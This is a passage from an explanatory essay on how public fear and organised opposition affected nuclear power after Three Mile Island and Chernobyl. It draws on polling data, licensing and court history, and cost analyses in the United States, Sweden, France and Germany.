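A pop-music station in Harrisburg broke the news, not officials. Its traffic reporter, known on air as "Captain Dave", noticed volunteer firemen gathering near the plant and called the station. It reported the accident at 8:25, more than four hours after the accident began.

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, told reporters that the accident was not serious. One of its spokesmen said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", although much of the core had already melted. Nobody knew this at the time, but he had no basis for being so certain. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the company's assurances at a morning press conference. The company then vented radioactive steam without telling him. That afternoon he told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

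The NRC did little better. On Thursday one of its officials said the danger was over for people off site (Walker 2004, *Three Mile Island*). On Friday morning a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Staff at NRC headquarters wrongly took this to confirm a dangerous dose on the ground outside the site and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh had trouble finding out whether the recommendation was sound. He first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, then around midday advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, said he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

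The governor's advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. The *Los Angeles Times* later remarked that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying. This is plausible given the doses now known. On that Friday, however, residents had heard four different things in three days, and even the chairman of the NRC did not know the condition of the core.

The most frightening news came on Saturday evening, when the Associated Press reported that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor could explode. NRC staff in Washington feared that oxygen was building up in the bubble. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom President Carter had sent to the site, told reporters that there was no immediate danger. By Sunday afternoon, as Carter toured the plant, the staff were realising that they had miscalculated and that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an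 explosion. Any explosion would have been chemical, like one caused by a gas leak. But in a *New York Times* poll taken after the accident, 36 percent of people thought that a nuclear plant could blow up in a mushroom cloud, which is some of the most direct evidence that Americans confused reactors with bombs.

Many of them had also just seen a film about a reactor accident. *The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 cinemas on 16 March, twelve days before the real accident. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-meltdown at a Californian plant, and Jack Lemmon plays an engineer who discovers shoddy construction there. The owners ignore his warnings and describe the incident as a routine malfunction. The film combined the runaway and accountability frames. In one scene a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.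 The AEC's suppressed 1965 study had also used Pennsylvania to describe the area a disaster could affect.

Fonda said that the film attacked greed, not nuclear energy, but its co-writer, Mike Gray, wrote privately that it explained "the fundamental horrors of nuclear technology". Walker notes that nuclear groups responded by sending information packets to news organisations, and that a reviewer for *The Progressive* expected the film to cripple two decades of industry advertising. The accident happened before pollsters could measure the film's effect separately, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer was right. The film did give journalists something to compare the accident with, and *Time* wrote that the plant spokesman's statements sounded as if they came from the script.

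President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its report, published at the end of October 1979, found that neither the company nor the NRC had adequate plans for informing the public. The company lost its credibility with reporters and officials because of how it handled information in the first three days. Many of the people who briefed the press were confused or did not know the facts, and many reporters lacked the technical knowledge to question them. The commission concluded that the accident's main health effect was mental distress.

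The commission found that reassuring statements about the state of the plant outnumbered alarming ones in the coverage it analysed, although a few newspapers gave a more frightening and misleading picture. This fits Mazur's theory better than one based on tone. The networks devoted about 40 percent of their evening news to the accident in the first week, and opposition rose even though much of what people heard was meant to calm them. But the reassurances came from people whose earlier statements had turned out to be false, and each new one may have strengthened the impression of a cover-up. Sandman et al. tested this kind of effect with invented news stories about a chemical spill. Technical detail made little difference to how risky readers thought the spill was, but stories about evasive officials and angry residents made them more worried.

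### What the polls recorded

Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Just afterwards, the two sides were almost equal, with around 45 percent each. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls taken in the nine months after the accident, tracks the gap between the two sides in surveys by the Harris company:

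| Date | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| April 1979 | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

If each poll questioned about 1,250 people, chance alone could change the lead by seven or eight points from one poll to the next. The fall in April was therefore real, and so was most of the recovery by August. The lead shrank again when the Kemeny Commission's report put the accident back in the news. Opposition rose and fell with coverage, as Mazur would predict. But the report also contained many damaging findings about the company and the NRC, and people may have been responding to those.

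Answers about plant safety hardly changed. In Harris polls from October 1978 and the week after the accident, the share who called nuclear plants "very safe" or "somewhat safe" went from 64 to 67 percent, and the share who called them "not so safe" went from 28 to 30 percent. One reason may be that, as Slovic and colleagues noted, people drew opposite lessons from the accident. Yet 50 to 75 percent, depending on the wording, denied that it was a freak event, and majorities consistently thought that Metropolitan Edison had concealed the danger. The accident seems to have changed what people said about safety less than it reduced their trust in plant operators and their support for building more plants.

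Opinion about nearby plants had turned much earlier. In 1956, as Walker recounts, 69 percent of Americans said they would have "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. By October 1978, 56 percent opposed having one there and 35 percent were in favour. When CBS News and the *New York Times* asked the same question soon after the accident, the answers were almost identical. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) collected about 230 surveys for the Department of Energy and found, in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, that local acceptance had been declining steadily since the early 1970s. Opinion on building plants somewhere in the United States stayed favourable and fairly steady until the accident.

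Three Mile Island therefore cannot explain why people stopped wanting a reactor near them. Their willingness began to decline while the AEC was losing its arguments about radiation and emergency cooling, and while utilities were proposing reactors in many more places. Either could have caused the decline. National support may have held up because the oil crisis made nuclear power seem necessary, while the danger fell mostly on other people's towns. In one national survey that Rankin and colleagues analysed, concern about reactor safety influenced whether people would accept a plant within five miles three to four times as much as concern about waste did. The belief that the country needed nuclear power to escape dependence on Arab oil had almost as much influence as concern about safety.

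The accident made both men and women more opposed to nuclear power, but women's attitudes changed much more. Two years later, men had almost returned to their earlier views, while women had not. By mid-1981, according to Rankin and colleagues, supporters of new plants still outnumbered opponents by 5 to 10 percentage points overall, because a strong majority of men supported them.

Opinion was less settled than all these percentages suggest. About a third of people said they were undecided when polls offered that option. Opposition could also shift by 40 points depending on how much assurance about safety a question included. Between 67 and 75 percent supported a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 percent opposed more licences if the government required better safety standards. No more than a fifth wanted to close every plant permanently.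 Many people seem to have wanted nuclear power only if it was made safe, so a poll could count them as supporters or opponents depending on whether it mentioned that condition.

### Swedish voters after Chernobyl

Researchers cannot use American polls to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of the news about it, because everyone saw much the same news at the same time. Chernobyl allowed a better test in Sweden, where some places received heavy fallout and others almost none. Fallout depended largely on where it rained as the radioactive cloud passed over, especially on the night of 28 April 1986. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared the authorities' aerial measurements of fallout in each municipality with votes for the Green Party, which opposed nuclear power. Nationally, the party rose from 1.5 percent of the vote in 1985 to 5.5 percent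 in 1988 and entered parliament for the first time.

Mehic's method comes down to a simple equation for each municipality *i* and election *t*:

Green vote = *a*ᵢ + *c*ₜ + *b*ₜ × falloutᵢ

The term *a*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences in Green voting between places, and *c*ₜ accounts for anything that affected the party nationally that year. The coefficient *b*ₜ measures the extra change in places with more fallout, compared with the 1985 election. If fallout turned voters against nuclear power, *b*ₜ should be near zero before 1986 and positive afterwards.

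In 1988, a municipality with fallout one standard deviation above average had a Green vote 0.19 standard deviations higher than it would have had with average fallout (a standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average). The figure fell to about 0.13 in 1991 and 1994, and after that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most contaminated places, the 1988 effect was much larger, about one standard deviation. Turnout did not change, and the gains came mainly from the governing Social Democrats. The results changed little when Mehic allowed for local incomes, education and votes in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power. One reason for caution is that the estimate for 1982, before the accident, was already about half as large as the one for 1988, although it was not statistically significant.

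Annual surveys showed the same pattern. Support for nuclear power fell furthest in the places with the most fallout, and the difference disappeared after 1994. People there were more worried than other Swedes about cancer, air and water quality, and future generations, but not more worried about a major accident at a Swedish reactor. They had some reason for the greater worry, since the authorities restricted local meat, fish, berries and mushrooms, and Sweden's radiation regulator expected about 300 extra cancer deaths nationwide over 50 years.

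Mehic also argues that local newspapers helped cause the change. Among all respondents, the share who were very worried about cancer was about 0.5 standard deviations higher in the most contaminated municipalities. Among people who read a newspaper at least six days a week, it was about 0.6 higher. This difference is too small to be strong evidence, because each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.2 and the frequent readers made up four-fifths of the sample. Mehic did find that newspapers in contaminated areas mentioned Chernobyl and caesium more often between 2013 and 2019, but he had no comparable data from the 1980s.

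The study is strong evidence that physical exposure to an accident's consequences can change votes for a few years. It provides less evidence about the media, and it cannot measure how much Chernobyl affected Swedes everywhere, because the national term, *c*ₜ, includes any change common to the whole country.

### Half a century of American opinion

In the mid-1970s, American supporters of new reactors outnumbered opponents by about three to one. They kept a narrower lead after Three Mile Island, but during the 1980s a majority came to oppose new plants, and after Chernobyl almost eight in ten did so in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. Support later recovered, fell and recovered again. Gallup asks whether people favour using nuclear energy to provide electricity, while the Pew Research Center asks whether they favour more nuclear plants:

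| Year | In favour, Gallup | In favour, Pew |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 46% | – |
| 2010 | 62% | – |
| Early March 2011, just before Fukushima | 57% | – |
| 2012 | 57% | – |
| 2016 | 44% | 43% |
| 2020 | – | 43% |
| 2023 | 55% | 57% |
| 2025 | 61% | 59% |

*Can Nuclear Go Local* (Lovering, Hobbs and Baker, 2021) reports that support for nuclear power tends to fall after major accidents and rise when people worry about energy supplies, as they did during the 1970s oil crisis and the Iraq War. The fall after an accident can be brief. Pew found less support for expanding nuclear power within days of the Fukushima accident, but a year later Gallup's figure was the same as before it. Support reached its low point in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when oil and gas were cheap. It then rose as energy prices, climate change and the electricity needs of data centres became prominent.

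First impressions of a technology do not always last. Americans initially favoured nuclear power. In a 1960 survey, 64 percent of responses supported using it for electricity and only 6 percent opposed it, yet opposition followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl left a bad impression, but support later returned to roughly its level before 1979. In Sweden, the effect of fallout on votes disappeared within about a decade.

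This does not mean that individuals changed their minds, because each poll questioned a new sample. Nearly half of American adults in 2025 were born after the Three Mile Island accident. People who formed their opinions in 1979 may have kept them while younger people formed different ones. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over decades.

National polling figures may also matter less than they seem to. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, a review of 50 years of research, concludes that most Americans think about nuclear power only when a pollster asks, and that few hold strong opinions. Many answers follow party loyalty. Republicans have long been 15 to 20 points more favourable than Democrats, and Pew's 2025 survey found a 17-point gap, although a majority of Democrats now supported new plants as well. Such weakly held opinions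 are easy to move in either direction, which helps explain why accidents and fuel prices both have visible effects.

In 2023, the National Academies committee described opposition to nuclear power as an obstacle that had persisted through decades of research into its causes, at a time when national polls showed majority support. Majority support can coexist with intense opposition because people who tell Gallup that nuclear energy is a good idea do not have to live beside a reactor, while a plant can go ahead only if the people who do live beside it consent or fail to stop it.

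## How opposition turned into rules and delay

People who opposed an American reactor could slow it down without persuading most of the country, because a utility needed two federal licences, help from state and local officials, and lenders willing to wait for years. Opponents could object at licensing hearings, sue the regulator, ask voters or legislators for a ban, or persuade local officials not to cooperate.

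### Licensing hearings

Anyone with an interest in a proposed plant could apply to join its licensing case as an intervenor, a party that could raise objections and appeal. In *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), Cohen studied a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases settled before 1977, 18 percent were uncontested and 33 percent involved a well-funded intervenor. Many other intervenors were neighbours who did little more than attend. A full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly for lawyers and expert witnesses. Licensing boards dismissed many objections before the hearing began. One group filed 223 objections to Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina, and the board accepted about a dozen for the hearing.

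Intervenors rarely won. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) reports from Cohen's earlier work that boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four major ones. But among applications from the same year, those that drew objections about accidents took 11 months longer on average, plus or minus about seven. Objections about environmental review were associated with a six-month delay, though that estimate is less certain. Procedural objections made no detectable difference.

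Cohen concluded that the regulator's staff took longer because intervenors had raised safety questions that the staff had not yet settled, and that legal manoeuvres were not the main cause of delay. But intervenors may have raised safety objections mostly against plants that already worried the staff, so her comparison cannot show whether the staff would have spent the time anyway.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a month's wait for a construction permit cost $3.6 million, about a third of one percent of the cost of building the plant. Cohen's estimate was about twice that. An 11-month delay would therefore add roughly 4 to 7 percent to the construction cost.

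### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

Lawsuits could affect every plant at once. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had long said that it had no legal power to consider any effect except radiation, although a large plant also pours warm water into the nearest river or bay. Its new rules, issued eleven months after the Act took effect, gave way as little as possible. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland challenged four of them:

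- Hearing boards could ignore environmental questions that no party had raised.
- Nobody could raise environmental questions other than radiation at hearings announced before March 1971.
- Boards could not make their own judgement on matters that another agency had certified as meeting its standards.
- If a plant already had a construction permit, the AEC would not formally consider its environmental effects until the owner applied to operate it.

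In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The court called the AEC's reading of the law "crabbed" and ruled that delay and expense did not excuse an agency from obeying it. It also said the Act covered plants begun before 1970, because they still needed approval to operate.

The AEC now had to review the environmental effects of every plant that was operating, under construction or awaiting a permit, and licensing stopped for about 18 months. James Schlesinger became the AEC's chairman the month after the ruling and helped decide not to appeal it. He told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its "political, social and commercial battles".

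Benson found that the average wait for a construction permit was 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for later applications. But waits had already been growing in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the increase.

Environmental review also let opponents question the need for a plant. In New York, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that saving electricity might make the second reactor at Nine Mile Point unnecessary. The licensing board at first refused to consider this, but the AEC overruled the board because it expected to lose in court otherwise. The board still approved the reactor, reasoning that the utility could close older plants if demand fell short. Soon afterwards, the utility postponed the reactor by a year because demand was lower than expected.

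### State bans and popular votes

Only the federal government may regulate reactor safety, so states that wanted to stop a plant had to find other grounds. In June 1976 California voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted new and existing plants, by about two to one. Days earlier the legislature had passed a milder law that barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Legislators justified it as protection against the unknown cost of storing spent fuel indefinitely, and in 1983 the Supreme Court accepted this reasoning.

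The ban exempted four reactors already under construction. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, notes that San Diego's utility lobbied hard to exempt one more, so at least one company still wanted to build. He thinks few if any other reactors would have followed even without the ban, because orders were drying up across the country.

Voters were often less willing than activists to restrict nuclear power. In November 1976, voters in six other states rejected measures like Proposition 15. In 1989, however, voters in Sacramento closed Rancho Seco, a working reactor owned by their public utility. Austrians voted in 1978 by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against opening the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf. The plant was already complete, but it never opened. In Sweden's 1980 referendum, all three options promised to phase out nuclear power eventually, and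 parliament then set a deadline of 2010. Sweden still has six reactors, so even a clear vote can have little effect if later governments change their minds.

### Shoreham

Local officials had little formal power over nuclear plants until the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980 the NRC began to require a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each plant. The plans normally relied on county police, school buses and local shelters, so a local government that refused to take part could threaten a plant's licence.

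In the mid-1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, and estimated that it would cost about $70 million. By February 1983 the plant was nearly complete and had cost many times that amount. That month the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that no emergency plan could protect residents in a serious accident. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. The county's experts also expected that, as at Three Mile Island, many more people would flee than officials told to leave. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county and refused to impose a state plan.

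The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and instruct the public, but a state court ruled that a private company had no authority to do this. The NRC allowed tests at up to 5 percent of full power in 1985, which made the reactor radioactive and so more expensive to dismantle. In 1987 the commission changed its rules so that it could approve a company's plan without local cooperation, assuming that officials would do their best to help in a real emergency. It granted Shoreham a full operating licence in April 1989.

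By then the company had agreed to give up the plant. It sold Shoreham to the state for one dollar and the promise of higher electricity rates and other financial help. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and had never supplied electricity commercially. Long Islanders paid for most of it through their bills.

The county's refusal was probably decisive in closing Shoreham, but it came too late to have caused most of the cost. State regulators blamed mismanagement for about $1.4 billion of the total. But once the plant was complete, the dispute kept it from earning anything while interest accumulated.

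Other local refusals failed. Massachusetts refused to plan for an evacuation around Seabrook, a plant just across the border in New Hampshire where police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters in 1977. But New Hampshire's government supported the plant, and the NRC licensed it in 1990 under the rule it had written partly to deal with Shoreham. The delay still hurt Seabrook's owners. The main one went bankrupt in 1988, and they had abandoned a second reactor there.

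### How a new rule reached a half-built plant

Regulators could change the requirements for a plant while workers were building it. Under two-step licensing, engineers could use new knowledge during construction, but a construction permit did not guarantee approval of the finished plant. *Impact of Public Policy and Societal Risk Perception*, an article in a construction engineering journal, argues that two-step licensing made regulatory ratcheting possible, which it defines as continuous, retroactive change in the rules for nuclear plants.

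Some of the changes were formal rules, but many came through "regulatory guides", in which the regulator's staff explained what they expected. A utility could legally ignore a guide, but doing so risked a longer review or a refusal. By Benson's count, the staff issued 36 new guides on plant design and construction in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978. Some of the new guides only explained existing rules, so the requirements changed less than the count suggests.

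An invented example shows why a late change costs so much. Suppose that a plant's pipe supports cost $2 million, and that a new rule calls for stronger ones costing $3 million. While the plant is still on paper, the rule adds $1 million. If workers have already installed the old supports, the owner has to pay perhaps $1 million to remove them and $3 million for the new ones, so the rule adds $4 million. If the work also holds up the rest of the plant for three months, and each month costs the $3.6 million that the Congressional Budget Office estimated for permit delays, the total is

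$4 million + 3 × $3.6 million = $14.8 million

The same rule therefore costs almost fifteen times as much when it is imposed late. Owners who started building with incomplete designs made themselves more vulnerable to late rule changes.

Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and critic of the industry, offered an explanation for the ratcheting in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He argued that regulators and the public would not accept more danger from the industry as a whole, so each plant had to become safer as the number of plants grew. In the simplest case,

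expected core melts a year = number of reactors × chance of a melt per reactor-year

The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the 22 reactors operable at the end of 1971 would have had a melt about once every 900 years. Utilities had about 230 reactors built or on order by the end of 1974. If all of them had opened, the country could have expected a melt about every 87 years. To keep the overall rate at its 1971 level, regulators would have had to make each reactor about ten times less likely to melt.

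On this account, the industry's growth could have led to stricter rules even without protest. But fear may have influenced how much total danger people would accept. A larger industry also gains operating experience faster, which reveals more faults to fix. A link between the number of plants and stricter rules therefore does not prove that regulators had a fixed limit on total danger in mind.

### Rules that fixed real faults

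Some of the new rules addressed dangers that nobody had taken seriously enough. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep its core covered with water. The plant had several backup systems, but their cables ran close together, so a single fire could disable them all. The Lewis panel later said the *Reactor Safety Study* had handled such common-cause failures badly.

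The NRC ordered existing plants to improve their fire protection. According to Cohen, this cost about $1 million per plant and was one of only two major changes that regulators had imposed on them by 1978. The other was stricter standards for emergency core cooling, which followed the hearings that critics had forced after the disappointing tests in Idaho. Meeting those standards cost much more, and Consolidated Edison closed its first Indian Point reactor rather than comply. Changes during design, however, were routine, and the regulator required amendments to every construction permit application it reviewed.

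Opponents also found real problems, or at least kept attention on them. Protests and state proceedings helped delay the Diablo Canyon plant, on the Californian coast, by about ten years. Earthquakes were one of the protesters' main worries. In 1981, days after the NRC first allowed the plant to load fuel and run tests, its owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong drawings to design some of its earthquake supports, because they had confused the plant's two mirror-image units. The NRC then suspended the licence.

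Benson tested whether slower licensing made plants safer, using the reports that owners of 115 reactors had to file between 1984 and 2020 about events such as failed safety equipment and unplanned shutdowns. A reactor whose operating licence took 1 percent longer had about 0.4 percent fewer such events. The average wait for an operating licence grew from 21 months for those granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 for applications filed after it, or 3.9 times as long, so the predicted change is

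3.9^(−0.4) ≈ 0.58

or 42 percent fewer events.

This suggests that scrutiny had some benefit, though most of these events were minor, and nobody can infer the risk of a core melt from them. The wait is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because the regulator timed its decision on an operating licence to coincide with the end of construction. A utility that built slowly for financial reasons therefore also waited longer.

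### Statistical evidence that opposition mattered

Benson also counted the documents that state governments filed in licensing cases. An increase of one standard deviation in filings was associated with a 9 percent longer wait for an operating licence. For applications made from 1975 onwards, the wait was 31 percent longer, though this estimate is based on only 43 reactors. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, states with more liberal policies filed far more documents. More filings were not associated with fewer safety events later, which suggests that state opposition may have added delay without improving safety, although Benson did not check how many of the documents were hostile.

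His 2019 study compares nuclear plants with coal plants in order to separate political opposition from the general expense of building in certain states. If high wages or strict land-use rules were to blame, coal plants in the same states should have cost more too. He compared 111 American reactors with 116 coal plants, mostly begun in the 1960s and 1970s, and allowed for their size, design and starting date and for local incomes. His cost figures leave out interest. For a state one standard deviation more liberal in its policies than another, he found these differences:

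| | Nuclear plants | Coal plants |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 21% higher | 3% higher |
| Construction time | 8% longer | 4% longer |

Both differences were statistically significant for nuclear, but neither was for coal. Reactors also cost more in states where more people said in a 1973 survey that the government spent too little on the environment.

The contrast with coal is uncertain. In Benson's estimate, the cost of coal plants could be anywhere from 16 percent lower to 27 percent higher, a range that includes the nuclear figure. His coal data also stop in the late 1970s, while many of the reactors opened later. He had no direct measure of opposition to individual plants, and the number of environmental groups in a state did not predict costs. The results fit the claim that local politics made reactors more expensive, but they do not prove it.

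Aldrich and Berndt (2016) released data on 228 American communities where companies tried to site reactors between 1954 and 1996. Barely half of the projects produced power commercially. Berndt and Aldrich, in *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?* (2014), found that regulation, collective action and the characteristics of the reactor best predicted whether a project succeeded. This finding suggests that rules and organised opposition both mattered, but opponents may have concentrated on projects that were already in trouble.

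### Why France kept building and Germany stopped

French and West German opinion on nuclear power was fairly close in the 1970s. In 1978, people who considered the risks unacceptable outnumbered those who thought nuclear power worthwhile by 2 percentage points in France and 11 in West Germany. The French anti-nuclear movement was then the largest in Europe, and its members had helped Germans occupy the reactor site at Wyhl in 1975. In July 1977, tens of thousands marched on the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, and one man died in clashes with the police.

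*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) attributes the different outcomes in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States to their institutions, specifically how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well governments could carry them out. France gave opponents few openings and had a strong central government, and a state-owned utility built nearly all its reactors. The West German government was not very open to opponents either, but the states issued licences and the courts could halt construction, as one did at Wyhl. American opponents had even more opportunities to intervene. Swedish opponents worked mainly through political parties and elections.

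Political allies mattered as well. French Socialists criticised the nuclear programme in opposition, then continued it almost unchanged after winning power in 1981, although they cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany that local people had fought. The French electoral system also made it hard for a new party to win seats. Germany used proportional representation, and the Greens entered its parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl, the much larger Social Democratic Party adopted a ten-year nuclear phase-out as policy. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and passed a phase-out law in 2002.

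James Jasper doubted that protesters deserved so much credit. In *Nuclear Politics* (1990), a comparison of the United States, Sweden and France, he argued that conflicts among officials, utilities and politicians decided the outcome. French officials who believed in the technology won those conflicts after the 1973 oil shock and committed the country to a large programme before opponents could organise. In the United States, utilities had to pay for their own reactors and cut back when the finances worsened.

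Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), went further and argued that opinion followed political success more than it caused it. They compared opinion in eight countries with how much of their 1974 nuclear plans governments had carried out by 1988. A positive number in the second and third columns means that opponents outnumbered supporters:

| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share reached in 1988 |
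|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| Britain | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

The share of people opposed to nuclear power in 1978 had a slightly positive correlation, about 0.3, with how much of their plans countries completed. We would expect a negative correlation if early opposition had stopped reactors. By 1987 the correlation was strongly negative, at about −0.8. (The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.) Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people who saw no chance of stopping reactors came to accept them, while people in countries that stopped building took this as proof that nuclear power was a problem.

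Eight countries are too few to settle the matter, and the Chernobyl accident happened between the two dates. Italy has one of the largest shifts in the table, but it fits the opposite explanation better. Italians turned against nuclear power after the accident, voted against it in a referendum in November 1987, and then closed their reactors. Britain's protest movement was weak and had little to do with the country's cutbacks.

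Koopmans and Duyvendak also found that reactions to Chernobyl depended heavily on politics. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials told children not to play on the grass and farmers left their lettuces in the ground, while authorities on the French side, around Strasbourg, declared similar lettuces harmless. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people in Germany had demonstrated against a planned fuel reprocessing plant. After the accident, protest surged in Germany but barely grew in France. Germany received more fallout on average, which may explain some of the difference. The Swedish voting study found that fallout changed votes within a single country, so exposure also matters.

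In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb objected that most earlier comparisons covered the same few countries and ignored public opinion and divisions among political leaders. In his analysis of 18 countries before Chernobyl, both factors helped determine how far governments cut their programmes, as did institutions and whether a country already had reactors. Eighteen countries are too few to rank so many causes reliably, but Kolb's idea that opinion matters most when leaders are divided and fear losing votes fits what happened later in Germany. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, with an election approaching in the state of Baden-Württemberg, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down temporarily. The Greens still won control of the state government, their first in Germany,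 and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

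## How much of the decline risk discussion explains

Germany closed working reactors because an accident frightened its voters. The American decline is harder to attribute to fear, because utilities stopped ordering reactors before the accident that most alarmed the public.

### What had gone wrong before 1979

The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey and his co-author Nathan Hultman argue from the timing of cancellations in their essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. About 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979, which roughly matches the official counts, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The fate of those later orders is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only 41 of them and utilities cancelled some after the accident.

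Koomey and Hultman think slower growth in demand was one of the main causes of the decline. US electricity use grew about 7 percent a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s, but only about 3 percent a year after the oil shocks. A utility planning in 1973 for 1983 would have expected demand to almost double (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). At 3 percent, demand would grow by only a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and the utility would need about a third less capacity than it had planned. In 1974 the AEC projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. In 2016, 500 could have met average US electricity demand, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

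Utilities were soon left with too many power plants. They try to keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than the highest demand they expect, a surplus called the reserve margin. The national margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975. A utility with a 35 percent margin and a 20 percent target has 12.5 percent more capacity than it needs (1.35/1.20 = 1.125), so if demand grew 3 percent a year, it could go about four years without opening a new plant. But utilities kept finishing plants they had already started, and the margin stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984.

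Borrowing also became expensive, with interest rates peaking at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power companies, whose investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, blames that law for ending nuclear construction. The law came too late to explain why orders stopped, but it may help explain why they took so long to resume.

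Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that the cancellations after the accident were different in kind. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors under construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built plant wastes far more money than dropping a plan, so conditions for utilities had clearly worsened. The accident could explain this, but so could the peak in interest rates, which came at almost the same time. A utility with surplus capacity would in any case cancel planned plants before half-built ones.

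### How delay becomes cost

A reactor earns nothing until it opens, and its owner pays interest on the construction money in the meantime. Suppose that the owner spends at an even rate over *T* years and borrows at interest rate *r*. A dollar spent *t* years after the start has grown to e^(*r*(*T*−*t*)) dollars by opening day. Averaging over the whole period gives

total cost ÷ construction spending = (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

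| Construction time | Interest at 4% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 12 years | 1.28 | 2.24 |

At 12 percent interest, stretching construction from 5 years to 12 raises the total cost by 63 percent, even if the amount of construction work stays the same. At 4 percent, the same delay adds 16 percent. Part of a high interest rate only compensates lenders for inflation, so the real burden in the 1970s was smaller than the 12 percent column implies. But the utility still had to raise the money and recover it from its customers.

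Koomey and Hultman think that weak demand led some utilities to slow construction of their own plants, adding to the delays caused by opponents and regulators. Victor Gilinsky of the NRC argued in January 1980 that weak demand was making long, expensive projects hard to justify. Slowing construction saved cash in the short run but raised the final cost.

The record of construction times fits either explanation. Among plants started between 1966 and 1972, the quickest took about five years to build. The shortest time then rose sharply for plants started in 1973, peaked for those started in 1974, and fell after that. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the 1973 and 1974 plants were far enough along in 1979 for the new safety rules to force expensive rework. Those plants were also half-built when interest rates peaked and their owners had little use for the electricity.

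### Who caused the extra cost

Interest explains only part of the rise in costs, because construction itself also became more expensive. Charles Komanoff's 1981 book linked rising costs to the growth of the industry and the stricter rules that came with it. He also found that costs and construction times fell by about 7 percent each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. Experience therefore mattered as well as rules, and during the boom of the early 1970s many firms with little experience took on large reactors. Koomey and Hultman add that many projects began with as little as 10 percent of the design finished.

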